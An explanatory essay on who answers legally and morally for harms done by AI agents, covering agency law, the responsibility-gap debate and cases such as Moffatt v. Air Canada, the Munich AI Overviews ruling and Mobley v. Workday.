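# Who Answers for an AI Agent: The Accountability of Its Human Principals

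## Principals, agents and what it means to answer for one

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages or changing records, without a human choosing each step. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Agents now respond to customers, screen job applicants, run errands and contribute to online projects, and one government has given an agent the title of minister. When an agent does harm, nobody can usefully sue, fine or dismiss it, so some person or organisation has to answer for the harm instead. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about who that should be and why.

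Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. A model that only writes can still do damage, but Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that a person has to read the output and act on it first. An agent can act without a person doing this, because software connects the model to a mailbox, a browser or a database. The agent checks what is there, acts, checks what has changed and acts again.

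An agent usually involves several parties. The developer builds the underlying model, the vendor sells a product made with it, the deployer puts that product into use, and the user gives it instructions. One company can be all four. A principal who also sets up and runs the agent is its owner.

Agents also fill social roles, which are positions that carry duties and expectations towards other people. Suppose a clinic has an agent answer its phone, and a patient calls to ask whether she should stop taking her blood thinner before a minor operation. The agent tells her to keep taking it. She would have checked the same answer if she had read it on an internet forum, but she does not check this one because she has called the clinic's reception desk, and people expect a receptionist to pass a question like that to a nurse. She trusts the answer because of the role, regardless of who or what fills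 it, and the clinic put the agent in that role.

### Accountability, responsibility and liability

A standard definition of accountability comes from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens wanted to establish whether European Union officials answered to anyone, and found that the word "accountability" had become little more than a term of praise. He narrowed it to a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is anyone who can demand an account, such as a superior, a court, a parliament, an auditor or even a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences ranging from fines and damages to a ruined career.

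Scholars have argued over whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction, even if no one imposes it, distinguishes being called to account from volunteering information. For a similar reason, he denies that transparency is enough. A company that publishes every log of its agent's activity is transparent, but it is accountable only if a specific person or body can question it about the logs and its answers can lead to consequences. One body need not do both. An ombudsman can expose a failure and recommend a remedy, while parliament puts pressure on the minister.

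It also matters who receives the account. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, borrows a distinction from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. In agent accountability, a delegate reports to the party who delegated the task. In forensic accountability, somebody answers for a harm under general moral or legal standards, regardless of the contract. Lechterman's example is the World Bank, which answers closely to the governments that authorise it but hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. Similarly, an AI agent may accurately log each step for its deployer while a stranger it has injured has nobody to ask for an account.

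Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves praise or blame. Philosophers usually require that the person had control over what happened and knew the relevant facts, two conditions they trace to Aristotle. Accountability can exist without either condition. Lechterman cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who held that people may have to account for what a subordinate, a pet or a technological artefact has done even when they are not to blame.

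Liability is legal accountability for harm, and courts usually enforce it by ordering the liable party to pay damages. A party can be liable without being to blame, because strict liability applies even to those who took reasonable care. Liability for negligence applies only to those who didn't.

### The law of agency

The law of agency is the set of rules that courts have long developed for people who act through others. In the United States the usual reference is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute. The relationship begins when the principal and the agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. From then on the agent owes the principal loyalty. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. If the agent finds them for $9,000, the agent may not bill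 the principal the full sum and keep the difference.

What an agent may do depends on its authority. Actual authority covers what the principal has told the agent to do and whatever the agent can reasonably understand the task to require. The implied part is necessary because nobody can spell out every detail. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, a principal wants a document delivered by ten the next morning and allows up to $100 for it. An agent who pays a courier $95 because the $75 postal service has been unreliable lately is probably within authority. An agent who spends $150 is probably outside it and may have to cover the extra $50.

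Third parties rarely see an agent's instructions, and the doctrine of apparent authority protects them. If a principal's words or conduct lead a third party to reasonably believe that the agent has authority, the principal must honour the deal. A shop that puts a man behind its counter in a company uniform cannot cancel a sale on the grounds that it had privately forbidden him to give discounts. The belief must rest on something the principal said or did, not just on the agent's own claim to have authority.

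A principal can ratify an unauthorised act by accepting it after learning of it, perhaps by keeping the goods. The principal then takes on the transaction as though it had been authorised from the start. Ordinarily the principal must know the important facts before the acceptance counts.

Vicarious liability mostly concerns injuries rather than contracts. An employer has to pay when an employee negligently hurts someone in the course of the job, even if the employer hired, trained and supervised with care. The usual justification is that the employer profits from the work and is better placed than the victim to reduce the risk or insure against it. The doctrine requires an underlying wrong, usually the employee's carelessness. Lawyers disagree about whether any of these rules applies to software, which can neither consent nor be careless.

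The victim in these examples can also sue the human agent. An AI agent cannot be sued, because a defendant has to be a legal person, meaning a human being or an entity, such as a company, to which the law gives rights, duties and the capacity to own property. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement on non-deliberate harms, takes this as settled. The law firm Freshfields summarises the final version, dated 7 July 2026, as saying that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable, and that existing English law can generally allocate responsibility among legal persons. The statement does not bind any court, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes, but its position on legal personality is orthodox.

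A judgment against an agent would achieve little unless a law gave the agent legal personhood and money of its own. Human agents behave partly because they can lose money or go to prison, and Riedl and Desai observe that software faces no such penalties. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders have argued that people can sanction an AI system by modifying or deleting it. Deletion may prevent the harm from happening again, but it compensates nobody, and the owner bears the loss.

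### The responsibility gap

If the agent cannot answer for what it does, the obvious alternative is to hold the humans behind it responsible. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this would be unjust for a growing class of machines.

He starts from ordinary objects. If a man uses a candle in the normal way and burns his house down, the fault is his. If the candle explodes, the fault is the manufacturer's, because nothing in the normal use of candles prepared him for it. Matthias then imagines a lift in an office tower that learns from the building's traffic and keeps adjusting itself to shorten waiting times. One day it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The lift was not defective, since trying things out and sometimes getting them wrong is how it learns. The argument runs as follows:

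1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. With a conventional machine, somebody usually has that control. The manufacturer fixes what the machine will do, and the operating manual hands control to the operator.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it works, in response to surroundings its maker never saw.
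4. The maker therefore cannot predict or prevent a particular action. Often the operator cannot either, because the machine is too fast to supervise or has better information than its supervisor.
5. Holding either of them responsible for that action would be unjust, and no other human is a better candidate.

Matthias calls the result a responsibility gap. He does not think society can avoid it by giving up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the work.

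Matthias describes the loss of control as gradual. A programmer can open an old-fashioned expert system, read its rules and correct them. Nobody can directly read what a neural network has learned, so its makers have to infer it from tests. Autonomous agents are also physically or digitally separated from their creator. They act beyond what Matthias calls the creator's "observation horizon", so the creator may hear of a fault long after it happened.

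Unlike the lift, which learns continuously, a present-day agent typically runs on a language model that stays fixed while the agent works. But the agent's conduct still depends on e-mails, web pages and stored notes that its developer never saw, and it often runs with nobody watching, so it is still unpredictable. The argument's opening premise is more vulnerable. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, and in law the premise is often false, because strict liability applies to people who could not have controlled the outcome. Even if nobody deserves blame for the stranded executive, a legislature can still make somebody pay him. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning of the dangers.

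Deborah Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, bases her reply to Matthias on decisions of that kind. She argues that funders, manufacturers, regulators and the public all push a technology in different directions, whereas Matthias writes as though engineering led by its own logic to machines that nobody can understand. She cites a 2012 Pentagon report that favoured robots which support human decisions over robots with more independence. A gap would open only if people decided both to release a machine they cannot predict and to accept that nobody will answer for it, and the first decision does not commit them to the second. Following Bovens's definition, Johnson holds that accountability rests on norms and expectations that people set for one another, so a machine's complexity cannot abolish it. There is also good reason to keep it, because it puts pressure on developers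 to make their products safe.

Johnson's argument refutes the claim that the gap is inevitable, but it is less useful to a person who has already been harmed and wants to know whom to approach. Johnson acknowledges that modern technologies pass through "many hands", and proposes that each party account for its own contribution, whether that is the design, the parts, the instructions or the use. That works when an investigator can trace the accident to one contribution. But an agent's harmful act may instead result from a combination of a vague request, a quirk of the model and a misleading web page, each tolerable alone. Johnson also grants that people could choose an arrangement in which no human answers for the agent. Her argument shows that this would be a choice, but gives no assurance that the people exposed to the harm would have a say in it.

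Zoë Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, concedes more to Matthias. Porter agrees that sometimes no human has enough control or knowledge at the moment of harm, but denies that this excuses anyone. A drunk driver who hits a child may have had little control at the time, yet we trace responsibility back to the earlier decision to drink and drive. Porter traces it back in the same way to the decision to delegate. One objection is that drunk driving is wrong in itself, whereas delegating a task usually is not. Porter answers that principals who delegate set the task going, put the system in a human's place and authorise it to act there, so what it does is attributable to them as if they had done it personally.

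One of the thesis's cases shows how widely this spreads responsibility. Jacinta is riding to the supermarket in a self-driving car. Striped shadows from the trees delay the sensors' detection of a child in the road, and the car asks Jacinta to take over with too few seconds left to prevent an injury. On Porter's account, the injury is attributable to Jacinta, who handed over the driving, to the engineers who set the system's limits, and to the regulators who approved it. They may not deserve blame, but to avoid it they must have taken reasonable care, considered whether the risk fell fairly on those exposed to it, and delegated for a purpose good enough to justify that risk. Clearing a minefield could be such a purpose, but Porter treats a trip to the supermarket as morally neutral, which is not enough.

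Porter admits that this is a severe standard. It would seem to condemn much ordinary driving too, since careful motorists also endanger pedestrians for convenience. One can accept Porter's way of tracing responsibility without accepting this standard for blame, but the tracing still requires identifiable principals who chose freely. Porter stipulates that they chose freely, while acknowledging that people may lose the power to opt out of autonomous systems at work or in public services. An employee whose manager orders her to use an agent fits the model badly. The account also does not settle how Jacinta, the engineers and the regulators should divide the cost, or provide a forum in which the child's family could question them.

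### Four kinds of distance

Matthias, Johnson and Porter all argue about what separates a principal from an agent's act. This separation, or distance, takes four forms, which obstruct accountability at different points.

Distance of knowledge exists when the principal does not know what the agent is doing, or could not have foreseen it. Matthias's observation horizon is an example. This distance most directly affects the duty to explain, because even a willing owner can tell a court or anyone else little if they kept no records and never checked what the agent did.

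Distance of control exists when the principal cannot stop or correct the agent in time. It can occur even when the principal knows what is happening. Jacinta's car had alerted her, but she still could not prevent the collision. A principal can also have control without knowledge, as when a supervisor has a working stop button but is not looking at the screen. Lack of control mainly affects judgement, because a forum will hesitate to condemn someone who could have done nothing, unless that person gave up control, as Porter's drunk driver did.

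Intermediaries are the people, companies or agents between the principal and the act. A deployer may have bought its agent from a vendor, who built it on a developer's model, and a user may have given the instruction that led to the act. Each can blame the others. The injured person may know that someone in the chain should answer for the harm but have no way to find out which of them to question.

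Anonymity exists when outsiders cannot tell who the principal is, even if the principal knows everything, controls everything and uses no intermediary. Agency law has long treated the principal's identity as something third parties need to know. Riedl and Desai explain that knowing it lets people decide whether to deal with that principal and directs liability to the right party if a dispute follows. Outsiders who do not know who the principal is cannot summon them to explain, so the process that Bovens describes cannot begin.

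## Air Canada's chatbot and Google's search summaries

All four kinds of distance are short when a company answers the public through an AI system on its own website. Visitors can see whose site it is, and the company can change the system or switch it off. Such a system is barely an agent, since it mostly writes text. Some companies have still tried to deny responsibility for that text, and since 2024 a Canadian tribunal and several German courts have ruled on their arguments.

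### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced prices for people travelling because a close relative has died. According to the chatbot, a passenger who had already travelled could get the reduced rate by sending a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to another page of the same site, where the policy did not allow claims after travel.

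Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the refund on 17 November, well within the 90 days. Air Canada refused. When Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, a representative admitted it contained "misleading words" but pointed out the link. Moffatt then took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims quickly and informally.

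In the best-known passage of *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers addressed the airline's argument that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Air Canada gave no reason for this position. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Later accounts often attribute that phrase to Air Canada, but it is Rivers's paraphrase. The airline's actual claim was arguably stranger, because it also covered human staff, and the law has long held principals responsible for their employees and for agents with apparent authority. Rivers replied that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

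He treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false or misleading information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses by it. Moffatt had to prove each part of the claim. Air Canada owed a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer, and the information it gave was misleading. Moffatt's reliance on it was reasonable, since a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. Relying on it also caused a loss, because Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

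Negligence, the remaining element, has the least support. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but he had no evidence of how it was built, tested or monitored. The airline did not explain what kind of chatbot it was. In effect, he inferred carelessness from the contradiction between the two pages and from the airline's failure to explain why customers should check one against the other. A company with good testing records might have had a real defence.

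Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The decision contains two addition errors, each of which cost Moffatt $10. By its own figures, the damages should have been $670.88.

No court has to follow the decision. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case on written submissions. Business Law Today, an American Bar Association publication, acknowledges that the ruling "is not a court decision". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a post to a mailing list for legal academics, Steve Hedley (2024) called the ruling "low-level" and its analysis rather superficial. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), on Barry Sookman's blog, presents the ruling as an incremental extension of earlier law, which already held people liable for automated tools they had programmed in advance.

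### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes and Google displays above the ordinary search results. In January 2026, a search for a Munich publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, produced an overview that began with "Yes". It said the shop was known for dubious business practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, demanding money they had already paid and changing its name to avoid detection. It ended with advice for victims. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning about other companies.

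The publisher's lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the address they had used and referred them to an online form. Three weeks later it asked for more information. The publisher and one of its companies applied for an interim injunction, and the Munich Regional Court I granted most of it on 28 May 2026. Google had argued that the text no longer appeared, and newer overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. But Google had given no binding promise, and the court thought the old claims could return. The judgment, LG München I (2026), awards no damages but forbids Google to repeat the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

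Google's main defence was that it only runs a search engine. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2018 that a search engine operator need not act until somebody draws its attention to an obvious violation of the law. No operator could vet the whole web, and without search engines the web would be unusable. The Munich judges refused to apply this to overviews, for several reasons:

- The model had not just listed pages. It had answered a question in its own words, under headings that appeared in none of the sources.
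- The overview contained accusations that none of the linked pages made. The judges gave this the most weight.
- Google had introduced the AI system, and only Google could influence its algorithms.
- Google cannot easily find out whether a stranger's web page is true, but it can compare its own summary with the pages behind it.
- People can search the web perfectly well without overviews.
- The publisher could not sue the linked websites, because none of them had made the accusation. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, nobody would answer for the others.

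The last reason resembles Matthias's responsibility gap, except that the judges treated the gap as grounds for holding Google responsible.

Google's lawyers also argued that users know they should not trust AI output blindly and can check the links. The court accepted that users can check, but held that a statement's maker is not normally excused just because readers could disprove it. German courts already apply this to newspapers, which are liable for a self-contained claim on the front page even if the article inside would correct it. The overview was also self-contained, and nothing in it suggested that it might be unreliable. The judges added that if users had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

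Google intends to appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Google told The Decoder that overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). That description is hard to reconcile with an overview whose central accusation appeared on none of the linked pages.

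In September 2026 the Aachen Regional Court extended the Munich reasoning to Google's AI Mode, the part of the search engine where users question the model directly. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes how AI Mode's answers attributed another former professor's suspension and criminal conviction to a hospital doctor. The doctor complained twice, and Google declined to act. The judges remarked that Google could have discovered he was right just by putting his objections to its own AI.

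The Berlin Regional Court II ruled the other way on 1 June, four days after the Munich judgment. A perfume company had objected to AI summaries that listed cheap imitations of its brands. In LG Berlin II (2026), the judges found that Google does not steer the content of the summaries and only creates the technical conditions for presenting what others have written. This is hard to reconcile with the Munich finding that only Google influences the algorithms. The legal questions were different, though, because the test in trade mark law is whether a company used the brand name in its own commercial communication. The perfume summaries also reported comparisons that did appear on the linked websites. SKW Schwarz, a German law firm that compared the two rulings, suggests that the result depends on whether people would understand the output as the provider's own statement.

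### Treating an AI system like staff

In *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders draw a general rule from the Canadian and Munich cases. They start from an old distinction between carriers and publishers. A telephone company carries whatever its customers say and is not liable for it, but a newspaper is liable for what it prints because it chooses the words. Internet companies have long claimed to be whichever suited them. Schneier thinks this is hard to do with an AI overview, because the model rewrites other people's words as a journalist might.

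The law should therefore treat an AI system as an agent of whoever deploys it. A company is responsible for mistakes in summaries written by people it hires, and it has to honour contracts that its human representatives sign in its name. If companies could escape these duties by using software, they would have a reason to replace careful employees with error-prone systems that cost less and shield them from blame.

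The point about incentives is strong whether or not software can legally be an agent, and it also applies to companies that deploy a system someone else built. One case before the Higher Regional Court of Hamm concerned a German beauty clinic whose chatbot described the clinic's two managing directors, known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They were not, and two other specialist titles the chatbot gave them do not exist. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, and that a contractor had built it and trained it only on the clinic's own, accurate texts.

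None of this helped the clinic. In its judgment, published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the court called the chatbot a technical means of communicating with patients. The judges thought the clinic had enough control over the chatbot because, after the complaint, it had easily stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a filter for the German word for "specialist". They saw no need to trace each answer to a human decision, since the clinic had decided to use the chatbot. The court ordered the clinic to stop making the claims and to pay €260 in costs, and allowed a further appeal.

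Schneier's comparison of chatbots with staff is inexact. Vicarious liability usually depends on an employee's carelessness, so a court applying the same rule to software would need another way to decide which errors create liability. Chatbots, unlike receptionists, also tend to come with warnings that they make mistakes.

### Disclaimers

A disclaimer may be a contract term in which the user agrees not to hold the company responsible, but such a term binds only the people who agreed to it. The Munich publisher and the Aachen doctor had not agreed to any such term, because they were the subjects of other people's searches. Moffatt was a customer and might have been bound, but Air Canada asserted that its conditions of carriage protected it and never produced them, so the tribunal did not rule on them. On the same mailing list as Hedley, Kelvin Low wondered whether such a term would hold up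 against a consumer in Canada.

A warning can also defeat a claim by someone who never saw it, by changing how readers understand the statement. This helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a court in the US state of Georgia decided in May 2025. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT gave an accurate summary when he pasted in parts of the complaint. He then gave it a link instead, and it first replied that it could not open the link. After he tried repeatedly, it invented an account in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the group's money. Riehl established within an hour and a half that this was false, and he never published it.

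Walters sued for defamation and lost on every ground. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), the court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output for "actual facts". ChatGPT had told Riehl it had no internet access, OpenAI's terms warned of errors, and Riehl already knew enough about the lawsuit to be suspicious.

This is compatible with the Munich ruling if what mattered was that Riehl was an experienced user who received a specific warning during the conversation. It is harder to reconcile if general terms of use are enough to avoid liability. Law professor Eric Goldman writes in his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if such disclaimers negate liability, "this litigation genre is moot". No newspaper could escape liability by printing "some of these stories are false" on every page. A general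 warning is weaker still when a company has given the system a job that invites trust. Air Canada put its chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions, so it could hardly expect them to ignore the answers. The Hamm clinic also argued that the public knows AI makes mistakes, but it lost its case.

### Errors that reasonable care would not prevent

Even a careful developer cannot currently guarantee that a language model won't invent things. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing this. The judge replied that this argument would make OpenAI liable for any mistake "no matter the care it took". That would be strict liability, and Georgia's defamation law requires at least negligence. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, and OpenAI's expert testified without contradiction that the company led the industry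 in reducing errors. Goldman points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which the court judged it.

The case also had weaknesses unrelated to AI. Walters was a public figure, so he had to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false or probably false. He admitted he had suffered no damage, and he had never asked OpenAI for a correction. Goldman concludes that the case offers only limited guidance for other cases.

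Google made a similar argument in Munich, that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but the judges answered that it had offered no evidence for this. They could be stricter because the publisher sought an injunction, which requires no fault in German law since it only orders someone to stop. A claim for damages ordinarily does require fault, so the ruling is narrower than the headline that Google is "liable" for its overviews. The court also left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, because the publisher had complained.

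Whether someone had complained to the company may be the most useful test of its fault. The NYU Engelberg Center's *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You’re a Criminal. Can You Sue?* describes a brief that a law clinic wrote about the Walters case. The clinic thought fault would be too easy to prove if a company only had to know that its model sometimes makes mistakes, because then nobody could offer a model. It thought fault would be too hard to prove if the company had to know that a particular output was false at the moment the model produced it, because people would then have no remedy even when a model kept repeating an accusation that the company knew to be untrue. The cases of the publisher and the doctor fall between these extremes, since both had told Google exactly what was wrong.

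A rule based on complaints does nothing for the first victim. Moffatt could have complained about the chatbot only after buying the tickets. The comparison with staff offers a better test than examining the company's own precautions, because it asks whether a careful person doing the same job would have made the same mistake. A careful booking clerk would have looked up the bereavement policy, and a careful writer would not have accused a publisher on the basis of an article about somebody else. Both companies would therefore have to pay for the harm, however well they had tested their systems. They would not have to pay for an error that a careful person would also have made, such as one copied from a convincing forgery.

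An airline would have to pay for each of its chatbot's errors even if the chatbot erred less often than its clerks. Airlines with excellent clerks already pay for their clerks' errors, and they treat the occasional refund as a cost of doing business. The case against liability for every error is stronger for a free service that answers billions of questions about strangers. Schneier accepts that the Munich ruling, if it stands, could be devastating for AI Overviews, but he would welcome it if it forced Google to make damaging errors extremely rare.

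### From words to actions

The rulings against Air Canada, Google and the clinic suggest a fairly stable rule that a company cannot disown what its system tells the public just because no employee wrote it. Agents that do more than write raise a different problem. Schneier mentions that Visa and OpenAI have partnered to build agents that make purchases for people, and asks whether Visa will take responsibility when one buys something its user does not want.

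The cases about words only partly help with this. A court can ask how a reader would understand an overview, but if an agent pays the wrong supplier or deletes a customer's account, there may be no statement to misunderstand. The Hamm court's emphasis on control applies better to agents, since a company can limit what an agent can do. But the judges inferred the clinic's control from how easily it had blocked a word once it knew about the problem. A company cannot block an action nobody there has thought of, and the money may be gone before anyone complains.

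## Workday's applicant screening and the lawsuit over it

The clinic in Hamm could not pass the blame to the contractor that had built its chatbot. In a case involving a similar arrangement, Derek Mobley, an American job applicant, sued the software vendor Workday in February 2023 over rejections by companies that used its software. He did not sue any of the companies. The case is ongoing, and the rulings so far concern whom applicants may sue and on what legal theory. No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

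Workday sells software for managing staff, including a system that employers use to receive and sort job applications. An applicant who clicks on a job advert is taken to the employer's website, where a Workday page asks for a password and a CV. Employers can also switch on features that assess applicants. One of these, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills it extracts from the job posting and the application, and gives the employer a grade such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Software that only grades CVs is barely an AI agent, but Mobley alleges that Workday's software also rejects people by itself. Workday maintains that the software cannot do so without some participation by the employer.

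### A complaint that named no employer

Mobley is a Black man over forty who has a finance degree, anxiety and depression. From 2017 he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes some of these applications in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Hewlett Packard turned him down for a job whose requirements, he says, matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

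A lawsuit against any one of these employers would have been weak, since each could say it had found somebody better. Only the whole series of rejections looks suspicious, and no single employer could see it. The applications had Workday in common. The legal scholar Kirin Chang (2026) notes in *Algorithm as Agent* that the complaint named no employer.

Judge Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she found that it did not show how Workday fell under the discrimination statutes, but she let him amend it. In July she allowed part of the second complaint to proceed. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so she ruled only on whether they would support a valid claim.

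The two main kinds of discrimination in US law are intentional discrimination and disparate impact, which arises when an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification, regardless of intent. Judge Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because being aware of a harmful effect is not the same as intending it. She allowed the claims of disparate impact based on race, age and disability to proceed.

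Mobley had accused Workday of aiding and abetting discrimination under California law. Judge Lin dismissed that claim, with permission to amend it, because Workday could only have aided somebody else's discrimination, and Mobley had not accused any particular employer of discriminating.

### What "any agent" means

The case was brought under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race and sex among other things, and two other federal laws, one on age and one on disability. These laws apply to employers and employment agencies. Workday argued that it was neither, because it only supplied software. But all three statutes define an "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer.

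The statutes forbid employers to discriminate and define employers to include their agents. Workday read that definition as making employers answer for what their agents do. Judge Lin read it more literally, so that an agent that discriminates breaks the law itself. Under that reading, the agent's liability is direct rather than vicarious. The agent in the ruling is Workday, the company, so the ruling does not make software a legal person.

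Workday relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's International*, a 1993 decision in which the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Judge Lin's, held that individual supervisors are not personally liable as agents of their employer. The court reasoned that Congress, having exempted small businesses from the statutes, could hardly have meant to make individual employees liable, and that an employer that has to pay for its supervisors' discrimination already has good reason to stop them. Judge Lin thought neither reason applied to Workday, a large company that, on Mobley's account, its customers do not tightly control.

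Workday also objected that this reading would make the category of "employment agency" redundant. Judge Lin replied that employment agencies find candidates for employers, whereas Workday allegedly screened people who had already applied. She therefore dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be an agent.

At the hearing, Judge Lin had asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without the knowledge of the employers who use it. The lawyer agreed that the employers could not be liable for intentional discrimination unless they knew. If the statutes did not cover the vendor either, it seemed that nobody would be liable. Like the Munich judges in the Google case, Judge Lin took this gap as a reason to reject the defendant's reading. The gap is narrower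 than her example suggests, because an employer can be liable for disparate impact, the only kind of federal claim Mobley has left, without knowing anything about how the tool works.

Judge Lin's ruling does not cover every vendor. If an employer sorts its applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty, the company that made the spreadsheet program is not the employer's agent, because the program plays no part in deciding whom to hire. Nor is the company whose e-mail service delivers the rejections. Workday's software, as Mobley describes it, recommends some applicants and rejects others, which has traditionally been the employer's job. Judge Lin saw no reason to treat a vendor differently because software did that job instead of a person reading CVs.

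Software that grades an applicant "low" does more than a spreadsheet but less than software that rejects the applicant. For Chang, whether the vendor is an agent depends on how recruiters use the grade. If they are free to ignore it but almost never do, the vendor has in effect made the decision and is an agent, but not if they treat the grade as one consideration among several. This test is sensible, but it makes a vendor's liability depend on the habits of recruiters at thousands of companies, which the vendor may not know and an applicant will not.

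### Control that employers rarely use

Chang thinks the harder problem is control. The *Restatement*'s other requirements for an agency relationship are easy to meet. Employers agree when they sign Workday's contract, Workday agrees at the latest when it performs the service, and the screening serves the employers' purposes. But employers cannot inspect Workday's scoring rules or supervise them as they run. A vendor could argue that it is an independent contractor, not its customers' agent, because they can neither direct nor monitor it.

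Chang answers that the law requires a right of control, even if no one uses it. A client cannot dictate how her lawyer reads a statute, yet the lawyer is still her agent. Under the *Restatement*, too, a principal may have no right to control an agent's professional judgement, and a principal who never exercises a right of control still keeps it. Workday's customers can cancel the contract, switch features off or reconfigure them, check the results and overrule individual decisions. They have handed over only the moment-to-moment screening. Chang calls this "Functional Control Inversion".

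Some of these powers are better evidence of agency than others. Any customer can cancel a contract, and a restaurant's power to cancel its tablecloth service does not make the laundry its agent. The power to reconfigure the screening or overrule a result is stronger evidence, because the employer can use it to change what happens to an applicant. But a recruiter who never looks at the applicants graded "low" will not know which of those results to overrule. Chang's argument may satisfy the legal definition of agency, but the employer's control over the screening remains distant in practice.

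Workday likewise told the court that its customers can "enable, disable, use, or ignore" its features. The more it stresses this, the easier it is to show that employers have a right of control, but the harder it is to show that they delegated a decision. The plaintiffs need to show both, so they have to argue that employers could have intervened but mostly did not.

Judge Lin asked which function the employer had handed over, rather than going through the *Restatement*'s requirements. She treated customers' lack of tight control as a reason to hold Workday separately liable. Chang reads retained control into her opinion, but a higher court that required proof of control might find the reasoning incomplete.

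Chang wants this firmer basis partly because the federal government's position has changed. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these statutes, supported Mobley in a brief in April 2024 but withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025. Between those dates, the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended the rule that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Chang argues that none of this affects the meaning of "agent", because courts give an undefined legal term in a federal statute its established common-law meaning unless the statute indicates otherwise. Since October 2025, California's regulations have expressly counted anyone who performs an employer's traditional functions through an automated system as an agent.

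### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Judge Lin let Mobley invite others to join the age claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged forty or over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". Members of such a collective have to opt in, whereas members of a class action are usually included unless they opt out.

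Workday replied that the collective had no members because the company does not make recommendations. Judge Lin pointed to Workday's website, which advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations". Workday had also argued that the applicants were "dissimilar in virtually all the ways that matter", as Mealey's reported in *Workday Says AI-Hiring Suit Inappropriate For Collective Action* (2025). They had different qualifications, and employers gave the software's output different weight. Judge Lin thought the applicants shared the most important question, whether the system disadvantaged people over forty.

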